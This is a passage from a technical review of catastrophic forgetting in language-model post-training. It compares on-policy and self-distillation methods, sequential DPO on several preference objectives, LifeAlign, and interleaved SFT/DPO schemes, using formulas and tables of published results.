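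The KL relation may still hold for preference training, with more drift causing more forgetting. To find out, researchers would need to train models on the same preference data with PPO, ordinary DPO and DPO on fresh pairs, each at several learning rates, and plot forgetting against KL divergence. Joshi and colleagues list DPO among the methods that still need this kind of tuning for both gain and retention.

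## Distillation on the model's own outputs

Training a model on its own answers seems to reduce forgetting. Reinforcement learning does this, but it needs a reward and usually gives only one score per answer. On-policy distillation also trains on the model's own answers, but a teacher model scores every token. The teacher can be an earlier version of the model, which helps restore lost abilities, or the current model with extra information in its prompt, which can teach new ones. The main experiments trained models on company documents, worked demonstrations and problems with checkable answers rather than preference data, so they are only indirect evidence about preference training.

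### How the teacher scores an answer

The student, which is the model in training, first writes an answer y to a prompt x. The teacher then reads the prompt and the answer and calculates how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. The update makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. With π_T for the teacher, the loss is

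$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 5%, the log-ratio is 2.48, which counts as a penalty. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 80%, the log-ratio is −1.39, which counts as a reward.

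Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, includes an example question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but a small student treated the question as arithmetic. A much larger teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

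Fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote is off-policy. It minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, from teacher to student, and trains the student only to continue text that the teacher would write. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it hasn't been trained to recover, and errors can build up. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own mistakes, but the student can't learn from text it never produces, so Thinking Machines Lab first adds new knowledge by ordinary fine-tuning.

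If the teacher is the starting model π0, this loss is the KL penalty from RLHF with the reward removed. Minimising it on the prompts used in preference training would undo that training, since the loss reaches zero only when the student matches π0. A developer who wanted to recover lost abilities and keep the alignment would have to distil on other prompts.

### Recovering abilities from an earlier version

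Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions well. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, on those documents. To limit forgetting, it used a form of replay, mixing in chat data made by having Qwen3-8B answer prompts from the Tülu 3 collection. Finally, it distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model on Tülu 3 prompts, without any of the internal documents.

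| Training | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Replay cut the loss in instruction following from 40 points to 6, but lowered the score on the documents by 7 points. Distillation then recovered 4 of the remaining 6 points, though part of that gain could be chance because IFEval has only about 540 prompts. The score on the documents also rose by 5 points, perhaps because the model had become better at answering questions in general. The results don't include distillation after training on documents alone, so they don't show how much it could restore without replay.

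The team also tried LoRA for the document training. The model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its instruction following, though the team published this result only as a chart. LoRA did better when the model was trained by distillation. On competition mathematics, rank-32 LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after supervised training on another model's answers, but by only 6% after on-policy distillation.

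Another test shows why a fixed teacher helps. When the team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers to chat prompts, instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The answers came from the model's existing distribution, so the average update was zero at first. But each batch is a small sample, so its own update is not exactly zero and changes the model slightly. The stored answers are then off-policy. In on-policy distillation, a student identical to its teacher gets a log-ratio of exactly zero on every token, so no batch changes it.

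In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested the same repair on more abilities. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry, tool use or medicine, then distilled from the original model on general prompts. This recovered 56%, 81% and 45%, respectively, of the loss on six general benchmarks, and changed accuracy on the new task by at most 0.2 points. They didn't test whether distillation after preference training would likewise recover much of the lost ability with almost no loss of alignment quality.

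*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the method works only if the teacher and student have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher offers capabilities beyond those the student has already seen in training. An earlier version of the student, used as the teacher, should easily meet the first condition but doesn't obviously meet the second. Since the repairs above partly succeeded, the second condition may matter more for gaining abilities than for restoring them.

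Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as an increasingly common component of training for reasoning and agentic models, and point to public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. Common use doesn't by itself show that the method restores lost abilities. In the Qwen3 results that Thinking Machines Lab cites, the purpose was to add ability. On-policy distillation raised a model's score on a mathematics contest from 55.0% to 74.4%, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with about ten times the GPU time.

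### A teacher that sees a demonstration

Shenfeld and colleagues also developed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the question x. The teacher's prompt also contains a demonstration c, which is a good answer to that question, and an instruction to write a fresh response. The student writes an answer y, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's, π(y|x,c). SDFT uses a separate demonstration for each question, whereas Askell and colleagues' earlier self-distillation used the same long prompt for every question.

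The aim is to learn what the demonstration teaches without copying its wording. On tool use, seeing the demonstration raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 100%. This isn't surprising, because the demonstration contained the correct call. The more useful finding is that the teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. The team argues that the teacher approximates the best policy close to the current one, which RL with a KL penalty would also look for. The implied reward is the increase in an answer's log-probability when the model sees the demonstration:

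$$r(x,y,c)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi_k(y\mid x)$$

Here π_k is the current model without the demonstration.

The team compared SDFT with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, updating all the model's weights in both cases. Each cell shows accuracy on the new task, then the average on six general benchmarks. The third row shows results for the repair described above.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
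|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Supervised, then distillation from the starting model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned the most and forgot the least on every task. After chemistry training, its instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 66.8, a considerable loss that does not show in the averages, while its scores on coding and one common-sense test improved. With supervised fine-tuning instead, instruction following fell to 35.3.

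The supervised runs may look worse than necessary because the team chose each method's settings only by accuracy on the new task. On chemistry questions, a better-tuned supervised run by Joshi and colleagues gained 3.5 points less than SDFT but lost only 0.4 points more general ability, although their benchmarks may have differed. Compared with such a run, SDFT's main advantage might therefore be that it learns the new task better.

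The team also trained a single model on the three tasks in sequence. With SDFT, the model learned each new task and kept its performance on the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning its performance on each task dropped as soon as training on the next one began. The team plotted these results on a scale where 0 is the starting accuracy and 1 is the best accuracy either method reached, so the curves show the pattern of forgetting better than how much accuracy was lost.

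SDFT also preserved a model's tendency to reason at length. The medical demonstrations contained no reasoning, and fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B-Think directly on them shortened its average answer from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, answers averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

How well SDFT works depends on how well the model can use a demonstration. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning, while 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did better by 4 and 7 points respectively. SDFT also needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", which made sense only for a teacher that had a text in its prompt.

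For preference training, a developer could show the teacher the chosen answer from each pair. This would leave out the information in the rejected answer unless the prompt included that answer too. The method might also fail when judges want a very different style, since Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT for large changes, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning.

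### When the student knows too little

In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (October 2026) tested SDFT on news published after the models' training data ended. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning and with their own method, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). In GCD, the teacher is given the reference answer and produces a probability distribution for each token of that answer, instead of for text the student generated. GCD is therefore off-policy, but its targets keep some probability on other reasonable words.

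Each cell gives accuracy on the news questions, then the average on five general benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 / 64.4 | 1.0 / 62.0 | 0.3 / 66.0 |
| Supervised | 36.8 / 57.4 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 48.3 / 60.5 |
| SDFT | 10.3 / 59.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 5.8 / 65.1 |
| GCD | 38.0 / 57.9 | 38.8 / 54.4 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

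Models trained with SDFT retained the most general ability in all three cases, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how little they learned. A student model with no information about an event writes wrong answers, and the teacher's next-word probabilities for those answers contain little that is useful. Models trained with GCD learned about as much as those trained with supervised fine-tuning, and two of the three retained slightly more general ability. Softer targets alone therefore seem to give only modest protection against forgetting.

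These results seem to contradict those of Shenfeld and colleagues, whose SDFT model answered 89% of questions about natural disasters in 2025 correctly, compared with 80% for supervised fine-tuning. But they gave the teacher the relevant article as well as the answer, and the SDFT model's accuracy fell to 75% when they gave the teacher only the article. They also tuned the settings for each method, while Zhu and colleagues used one learning rate per model for all methods.

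SDFT also had problems with tasks the models could already partly do. On tool use, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 52.6% to 35.1% while leaving its general ability unchanged. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it improved the new task slightly more than supervised fine-tuning did but preserved less general ability, with an average score of 59.1 compared with 60.8. SDFT's low forgetting in the original experiments therefore doesn't carry over to every model and setting.

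### A teacher that sees feedback

Self-distillation can also use feedback on the student's own attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their method SDPO, or self-distillation policy optimisation. The student answers a question, and the same model then reassesses that answer with feedback f in its prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

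Training treats the second distribution as fixed, since otherwise the teacher could move towards the student and learn to ignore the feedback.

In one example, the student writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model lowers the probability of the tokens that set the end of the range and leaves most of the others unchanged. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same score. For programming problems, the feedback can be an error message or a correct solution that the model found on another attempt.

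The team trained Qwen3-8B on 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest questions. Training used half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them. They compared SDPO with GRPO and with off-policy fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial teacher. They then tested the models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), and two parts of ArenaHard-v2, in which a language model judges answers to real users' requests.

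| Training | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| Off-policy fine-tuning | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

SDPO gained the most in coding and lost the least on average on the other tests, so weaker learning can't explain its retention. But its lead over GRPO on those other tests is only 0.6 points, and the table has no error bars. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that on-policy methods don't suffer from catastrophic forgetting. This fits the MMLU-Pro results but not ArenaHard, where scores fell with all three methods. ArenaHard is the closest measure here to alignment quality, so training on coding may have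 made the model's answers to ordinary requests slightly worse.

The teacher has to change slowly, if at all. When it used the student's latest weights, the best coding score in the first 90 steps was 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%. A teacher updated by exponential moving average, which mixes a small share of the student's weights into the teacher's after each step, reached 49.3%. Shenfeld and colleagues also found SDFT unstable without this averaging, though their frozen teacher did noticeably worse than the averaged one.

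### Why a self-teacher can increase forgetting

*Denser ≠ Better*, published in July 2026, argues that training a model on its own answers isn't enough to make self-distillation safe. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by two methods, using each half the time. A reward for correctness favours neither method. But a teacher shown a solution that uses the first method may give that method a 90% probability, and distillation then shifts the student towards it without making the student more accurate. Because every token is a training target, the student can also pick up the teacher's formatting habits and stray phrases.

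This drift may be useful in preference training, because judges may prefer one of two correct answers, and shifting the model towards that answer is then part of the goal. The argument applies more clearly to habits that come only from the teacher's prompt.

To test the idea, the study trained models with SDPO or GRPO on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on contest mathematics and 65.7% on science, compared with GRPO's 44.7% and 56.4%. By the end of the sequence, the frozen-teacher model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the 32.7% before training, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. SDPO with a faster-changing teacher collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

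The comparison doesn't isolate self-distillation as the cause. For one of the main models, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the reported learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for SDPO and 10⁻⁶ for GRPO, and each SDPO update covered four times as many questions. GRPO may therefore have retained more because it trained more gently, which would also fit its smaller gains on the first two tasks. SDPO's collapse is still a serious warning, because the study took its learning rates from Hübotter and colleagues' own work.

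Training on a single subject gave more mixed results. After mathematics training, SDPO with a frozen teacher lost 7.1 points on logic puzzles and 4.2 on difficult science questions, while GRPO lost less than a point on either. After science training, SDPO improved from 32.7% to 55.6% on contest mathematics and from 81.6% to 89.8% on logic. Some of these gains may come from shorter answers, which are more likely to finish within a length limit. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

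The losses were largest on tasks moderately similar to the training subject. The study suggests that such tasks are similar enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit. If that holds for preference training, general benchmarks that are very different from the training prompts could miss much of the damage.

The speed of the teacher's updates also mattered. If the teacher's weights move 5% of the way towards the student's at each step, the original weights make up only about 8% of the teacher after 50 steps. The teacher then no longer keeps the student close to its old behaviour, and any odd habit the student picks up can pass to the teacher and become a training target. In mathematics training, this setting gave an average of 65.3% across five benchmarks, lower than the 67.4% before training. A frozen teacher gave 71.9%. Replacing the teacher with the current student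 every ten steps, and keeping it frozen in between, gave 72.9%.

More supervision didn't always help. In *Denser ≠ Better*, also distilling the model's written reasoning improved results for tool use, where the reasoning is short and structured. It worsened results for mathematics and science, where long reasoning often contains false starts and redundant checks.

Partly reversing the weight change reduced the losses. The study kept only the 16 strongest components of each matrix's weight change in the mathematics-trained SDPO model, and halved them. The merged model kept about 74% of the gain in contest mathematics and recovered nearly 70% of the loss on logic puzzles. It scored 50.2% in mathematics, compared with GRPO's 44.7%. On other subjects, its average was slightly below the starting model's, while GRPO's was 1.7 points above the starting model's. This supports combining self-distillation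 with weight averaging, at least after one round of training.

Developers could also have the student match the teacher only partly. In the model of SDFT in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, a demonstration affects both which new behaviour the teacher favours and how much probability it leaves on old behaviour. A student that matches the teacher completely will inherit any loss of old behaviour the demonstration causes. For this reason, *iSDFT* (2026) describes ordinary SDFT as a "maximum-plasticity choice", and lets developers set how much information the student's target contains. In ordinary SDFT, that level equals the teacher's. In preference training, this setting might work much like β, trading some new learning for staying closer to the current model.

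## Training on several preferences in sequence

The defences described so far mostly protect abilities that a model had before preference training. But developers often align a model in several rounds, perhaps one for helpfulness and another for safety, and a later round can weaken what the model learned in an earlier one. For example, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may start answering them again after further training for helpfulness.

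### Measuring what is left of an earlier round

Researchers detect this by testing every objective after every stage and comparing the results with one fixed model. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) does this for DPO on two objectives in turn, using the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the fixed reference. Each held-out preference pair is scored by β times the difference between DPO's log-ratios for the chosen and rejected answers. A positive score means that training has made the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The paper reports the average score, called the margin, and the share of pairs with a positive score, called relative accuracy. By definition, the starting model has a margin of 0 and a relative accuracy of 50%.

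Unlike the preference accuracy used earlier, relative accuracy can count a pair as a success even if the model still ranks the rejected answer higher. For example, a pair counts if the rejected answer was 5 nats ahead before training and is 2 nats ahead afterwards.

The baseline has to stay fixed because DPO's own reference changes between stages. The second stage used the model produced by the first stage as its reference. If the first objective were measured against that model, it would start the second stage at zero, which would hide how much of the earlier gain survived.

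### Four pairs of objectives

The team trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on all seven matrices in each layer, with β = 0.3 and one pass over up to 9,000 pairs per stage. The second stage continued training the same adapter. They ran both orders on four datasets:

- HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness sets share less than 1% of their prompts, and no pair appears in both with its labels reversed.
- HelpSteer2 rates answers for verbosity (how much detail they give) and coherence.
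- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers harmlessness and helpfulness, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which gives a much stronger signal.
- UltraFeedback rates instruction following and honesty, which tend to favour the same answers.

Each cell gives relative accuracy, then the margin.

| Dataset and order | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 1 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
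|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 67.0% / 0.93 | 61.4% / 0.71 | 38.1% / −0.51 | 57.8% / 0.28 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 66.1% / 0.73 | 55.4% / 0.23 | 41.1% / −0.36 | 59.7% / 0.61 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 86.1% / 4.05 | 80.1% / 3.78 | 51.2% / −0.01 | 59.8% / 1.02 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 66.0% / 0.93 | 57.0% / 0.72 | 45.3% / −0.36 | 83.9% / 3.78 |
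| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 95.6% / 14.07 | 95.9% / 16.93 | 51.4% / 0.76 | 58.7% / 1.58 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 67.3% / 0.62 | 57.4% / 1.23 | 73.5% / 1.32 | 95.4% / 13.18 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 85.1% / 8.20 | 87.8% / 15.11 | 84.3% / 7.47 | 86.0% / 13.57 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 82.4% / 5.33 | 84.1% / 13.11 | 85.8% / 6.15 | 87.9% / 15.75 |

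Bhandari and colleagues conclude that forgetting does not follow a single pattern. On HH-RLHF, the second stage always weakened the first objective, but it stayed above the starting model's level. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training after harmlessness training did not reduce harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, the second stage improved the first objective. Honesty training alone raised relative accuracy on instruction following slightly more than instruction-following training did, so the second stage on UltraFeedback was probably similar to further training on the first objective.

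The first-stage results give some indication of how the objectives will interact in the second stage. On HH-RLHF, training for one objective pushed the other below the starting model, and the same conflict appeared when the order was reversed. On UltraFeedback, each objective helped the other whether it was trained first or second. But a neutral first-stage result does not rule out a loss in the second. Harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF left helpfulness at 51.4% when it came first, but reduced helpfulness by 9.9 points when it came second.

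One measure isn't enough. In that last case, the average helpfulness margin doubled while relative accuracy fell, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. The team also looked at individual pairs, using each answer's average log-probability per token. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident lost the most (0.093), while the least confident quarter didn't change. On UltraFeedback, the most confident quarter gained the most.

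### What the results say about LoRA

In five of the eight runs, the first objective lost between 5.6 and 10.7 points of relative accuracy, or between a sixth and two-thirds of what it had gained in the first stage. These losses occurred with rank-32 LoRA adapters, so such an adapter doesn't protect earlier preferences by itself. DPO's drift penalty didn't prevent the losses either, even though in the second stage it penalised drift from the model that had already learned the first objective.

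The study has no full fine-tuning runs for comparison, so LoRA may have reduced the forgetting or made it worse. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, LoRA led to more forgetting than full fine-tuning. The team also ran each training order only once, used the same learning rate throughout, and scored ready-made answers instead of the models' own.

To find out why preferences changed, the team compared the gradients of the first and second objectives during stage 2. Their average cosine similarity ranged from −0.007 to 0.028, where −1 would mean that the objectives pulled in opposite directions. The team takes this as evidence against direct conflict and for more indirect causes, such as drift, but calls it suggestive rather than causal.

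Even that conclusion may be too strong, because gradients from small batches are mostly noise, which pulls the measured cosine towards zero. Suppose the part of each gradient that is consistent across batches is a tenth of its total length. If the consistent parts for two objectives had a cosine of −0.5, the measured cosine would be about −0.005. Values this small could therefore hide a real conflict between the objectives.

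The team also found that the second stage moved the adapter at right angles to the first-stage adapter. This means very little, because the comparison is mostly with random starting values and hardly at all with what the first stage had learned. Under LoRA's standard initialisation, the starting values of the A matrices alone would give these adapters a length of about 48.9, and the reported lengths after stage 1 are all between 48.8 and 49.4.

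### Combining adapters from successive tasks

If each stage trains an adapter, developers can keep the result of each stage and combine them afterwards. Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, proposed an early version called COFS-DPO. For each task it trains two LoRA adapters at different speeds, with an extra loss term that compares their preferences, and swaps their roles whenever the slow one is doing better. After two tasks, it combines the fast adapters:

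$$\theta = \beta_1\theta_1 + \beta_2\theta_2$$

It chooses the weights β₁ and β₂ (not DPO's β) using a small sample of stored data from both tasks, and about 500 examples were enough.

The test used summaries of Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about 28 other subjects. With Llama 3 at rank 16, COFS-DPO raised the reward score on the first task from 5.87 after stage 1 to 7.29 at the end. With plain DPO, the score went from 5.81 to 5.82.

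Neither plain DPO nor any other baseline had forgotten anything, although Qi and colleagues present the gain as better memory. Learning to summarise one kind of post helps a model summarise another. The experiment shows that combining adapters can help with related tasks, but it doesn't show whether this protects preferences that conflict. Some of the gain may also come from a larger change to the model's weights, since the published algorithm doesn't require the two adapters' coefficients to add up to one.

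### LifeAlign

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested a more elaborate method on six tasks in a row: instruction following, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, a second safety dataset and truthfulness. At each stage, the method replays examples from earlier tasks by mixing a buffer of them with the new data.

It then trains with a modified DPO loss called focalised preference optimisation:

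$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}} = -\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)^2\log\sigma(r)$$

Here r is again DPO's gap multiplied by β. As the model learns a pair, the squared factor reduces the push on that pair more sharply than DPO does. At r = 0, the new loss pushes about 60% as strongly as DPO, and once σ(r) reaches 0.9, it pushes 3% as strongly. On a pair that has gone badly wrong, with σ(r) at 0.1, it pushes about 20% more strongly. This is meant to focus each update on new or forgotten preferences and to stop old ones from drifting through needless repetition.

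After each task, LifeAlign uses singular value decomposition to compress the change to each LoRA matrix. It keeps only the components with the largest singular values, enough to account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values, and treats the rest as noise.

Next, it compares the compressed change with the changes from earlier tasks. It divides the new change into a part Δ∥ that lies along directions used before and a part Δ⊥ at right angles to them, then adds

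$$\Delta_\perp + \lambda\,\Delta_\parallel, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

to the stored adapter. The overlapping part therefore counts for half. Li and colleagues describe that part as the one that conflicts with earlier learning, but the formula also halves an update that would reinforce it. By the sixth task there are at most five earlier directions for each matrix, so this step can only matter if the tasks change the weights in similar ways.

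They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and had a DeepSeek model judge the answers. The table shows the average change in scores on earlier tasks from the end of each task's own training stage to the end of the sequence. It also gives the final score across all six tasks, and an average of that score with two measures of word overlap.

| Method | Change on earlier tasks | Final judge score | Final average, three measures |
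|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | −9.21 | 39.72 | 22.34 |
| EWC (penalty on changing important weights) | −11.82 | 46.15 | 26.09 |
| O-LoRA (new adapters at right angles to old ones) | −18.28 | 48.66 | 23.50 |
| L2P (separate learned prompts) | 3.26 | 34.04 | 18.81 |
| CPPO (PPO adapted for continual learning) | −10.2 | 46.05 | 25.89 |
| Replay | −6.66 | 49.11 | 32.22 |
| LifeAlign | 1.31 | 57.42 | 37.67 |
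| All six tasks trained together | – | 57.01 | 38.00 |

LifeAlign performed almost as well as training on all the preferences at once, which is usually the upper limit for a sequential method. L2P forgot nothing, but it had the lowest final score because it learned so little.

O-LoRA keeps new adapters perpendicular to old ones, yet it had the largest loss on earlier tasks. Much of that loss came at the end, since its average score over the first five stages was about 60. Perpendicular weight changes can evidently still interfere with each other's effects on the model's answers, so keeping them perpendicular does not reliably prevent forgetting.

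In LifeAlign's ablation, the final judge score was 49.11 without the new loss or the merging procedure. The new loss alone raised it to 51.83, merging alone to 55.63, and both together to 57.42. Merging therefore accounted for most of the gain, although the ablation doesn't separate the effect of compression from that of halving overlaps.

LifeAlign's advantage over replay depends on the starting model. The advantage was 8.3 points on Qwen and 3.5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 0.7 on Mistral-7B, where LifeAlign also lost 1.74 points on earlier tasks. Reversing the task order on Qwen made little difference to LifeAlign's retention. The main results have no error bars, and the baselines don't include self-distillation, which preserved earlier skills in Shenfeld and colleagues' three-task sequence.

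### Supervised and preference training in sequence

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training can also undo each other. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, which they revised in November 2025, prove that running the two in sequence can be suboptimal however long each stage lasts. They measure success by a weighted sum of the two losses:

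$$\lambda f_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)f_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)$$

They show that in a simplified model where only the last layer learns, there are datasets on which DPO followed by supervised training always ends a fixed distance above the lowest possible value of this sum.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight θ, the DPO loss is θ², and the supervised loss is (θ − 1)². DPO moves θ to 0, and supervised training then moves it to 1. The average of the two losses is 0.5 there, but it would be 0.25 at θ = 0.5. More supervised training would not close that gap.

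However, stopping the second stage halfway would close it. The theorem assumes that both stages have the same number of steps and applies only when that number is large enough, so it doesn't rule out a short, gentle second stage. It also doesn't show that every pair of datasets behaves this way. For example, UltraFeedback's two objectives improved together.

Minimising both losses at once would address this, but it requires both gradients at every step, which takes a lot of compute. ALRIGHT instead picks one loss at random for each update, choosing DPO with probability λ, so at λ = 0.75 about three-quarters of the updates use preference pairs. The average update is the same as for the combined loss. In the simplified model, the gap shrinks towards zero roughly as log T/√T after T updates.

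MAXRIGHT measures how far the DPO and supervised losses are from their best achievable values, weights the two distances by λ and 1 − λ, and updates the model on the loss with the larger weighted distance. With equal weights, if the DPO loss is 0.2 from its best value and the supervised loss is 0.5 away, the next update is supervised. To save time, the main experiments checked both losses only every ten steps. Checking every 1,000 steps made the model swing back and forth between the objectives. MAXRIGHT needs an estimate of the best values, which Fernando and colleagues obtained by training separately on each loss.

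They tested the methods on Llama-3-8B, with supervised data written by GPT-4 and preference pairs from HH-RLHF. Here the sequential runs did supervised training before DPO, which is the more usual order, for four passes in total. Each cell gives MMLU accuracy, then the win rate against HH-RLHF's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | λ = 0.25 (3 supervised passes, 1 DPO) | λ = 0.5 (2 and 2) | λ = 0.75 (1 and 3) |
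|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2% / 57.2% | 72.8% / 65.6% | 72.7% / 59.4% |
| Both losses at every step | 73.5% / 81.9% | 73.4% / 84.2% | 72.3% / 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7% / 88.3% | 72.7% / 85.8% | 75.5% / 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4% / 86.6% | 73.4% / 86.1% | 74.2% / 83.8% |

Interleaving raised the win rate by 20 to 31 points. The interleaved models also scored higher on MMLU in four of the six comparisons, by at most 2.8 points. Using both losses at every step took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little or no time. These times seem to leave out the separate runs MAXRIGHT needs first, though developers can reuse the results of those runs for other values of λ.

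The judge behind the win rates may have favoured longer, more orderly answers. In the published examples, the interleaved models gave answers of this kind, closer to the GPT-4 text in the supervised data, while the sequential model's answers were short and chatty, as many HH-RLHF answers are. Asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model began "Lures for fish. And stuff." It had probably lost the style of answering learned in the supervised stage, but it may have learned the preferences just as well. In a similar experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, sequential training reached a better DPO loss than the interleaved methods.

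The comparison also favours interleaving because the joint methods stopped once they reached a target set by an earlier ALRIGHT run, while the sequential runs always continued to the end. Some of the sequential models' losses may therefore come from overtraining. All the runs used LoRA, which again did not prevent the second stage from displacing what the models learned in the first.

ALRIGHT works much like the replay of pretraining text in InstructGPT, except that it alternates between the two losses instead of adding their gradients. It needs both datasets from the start, so developers who get new preference data after a model is finished can interleave it only with the earlier data they have kept.
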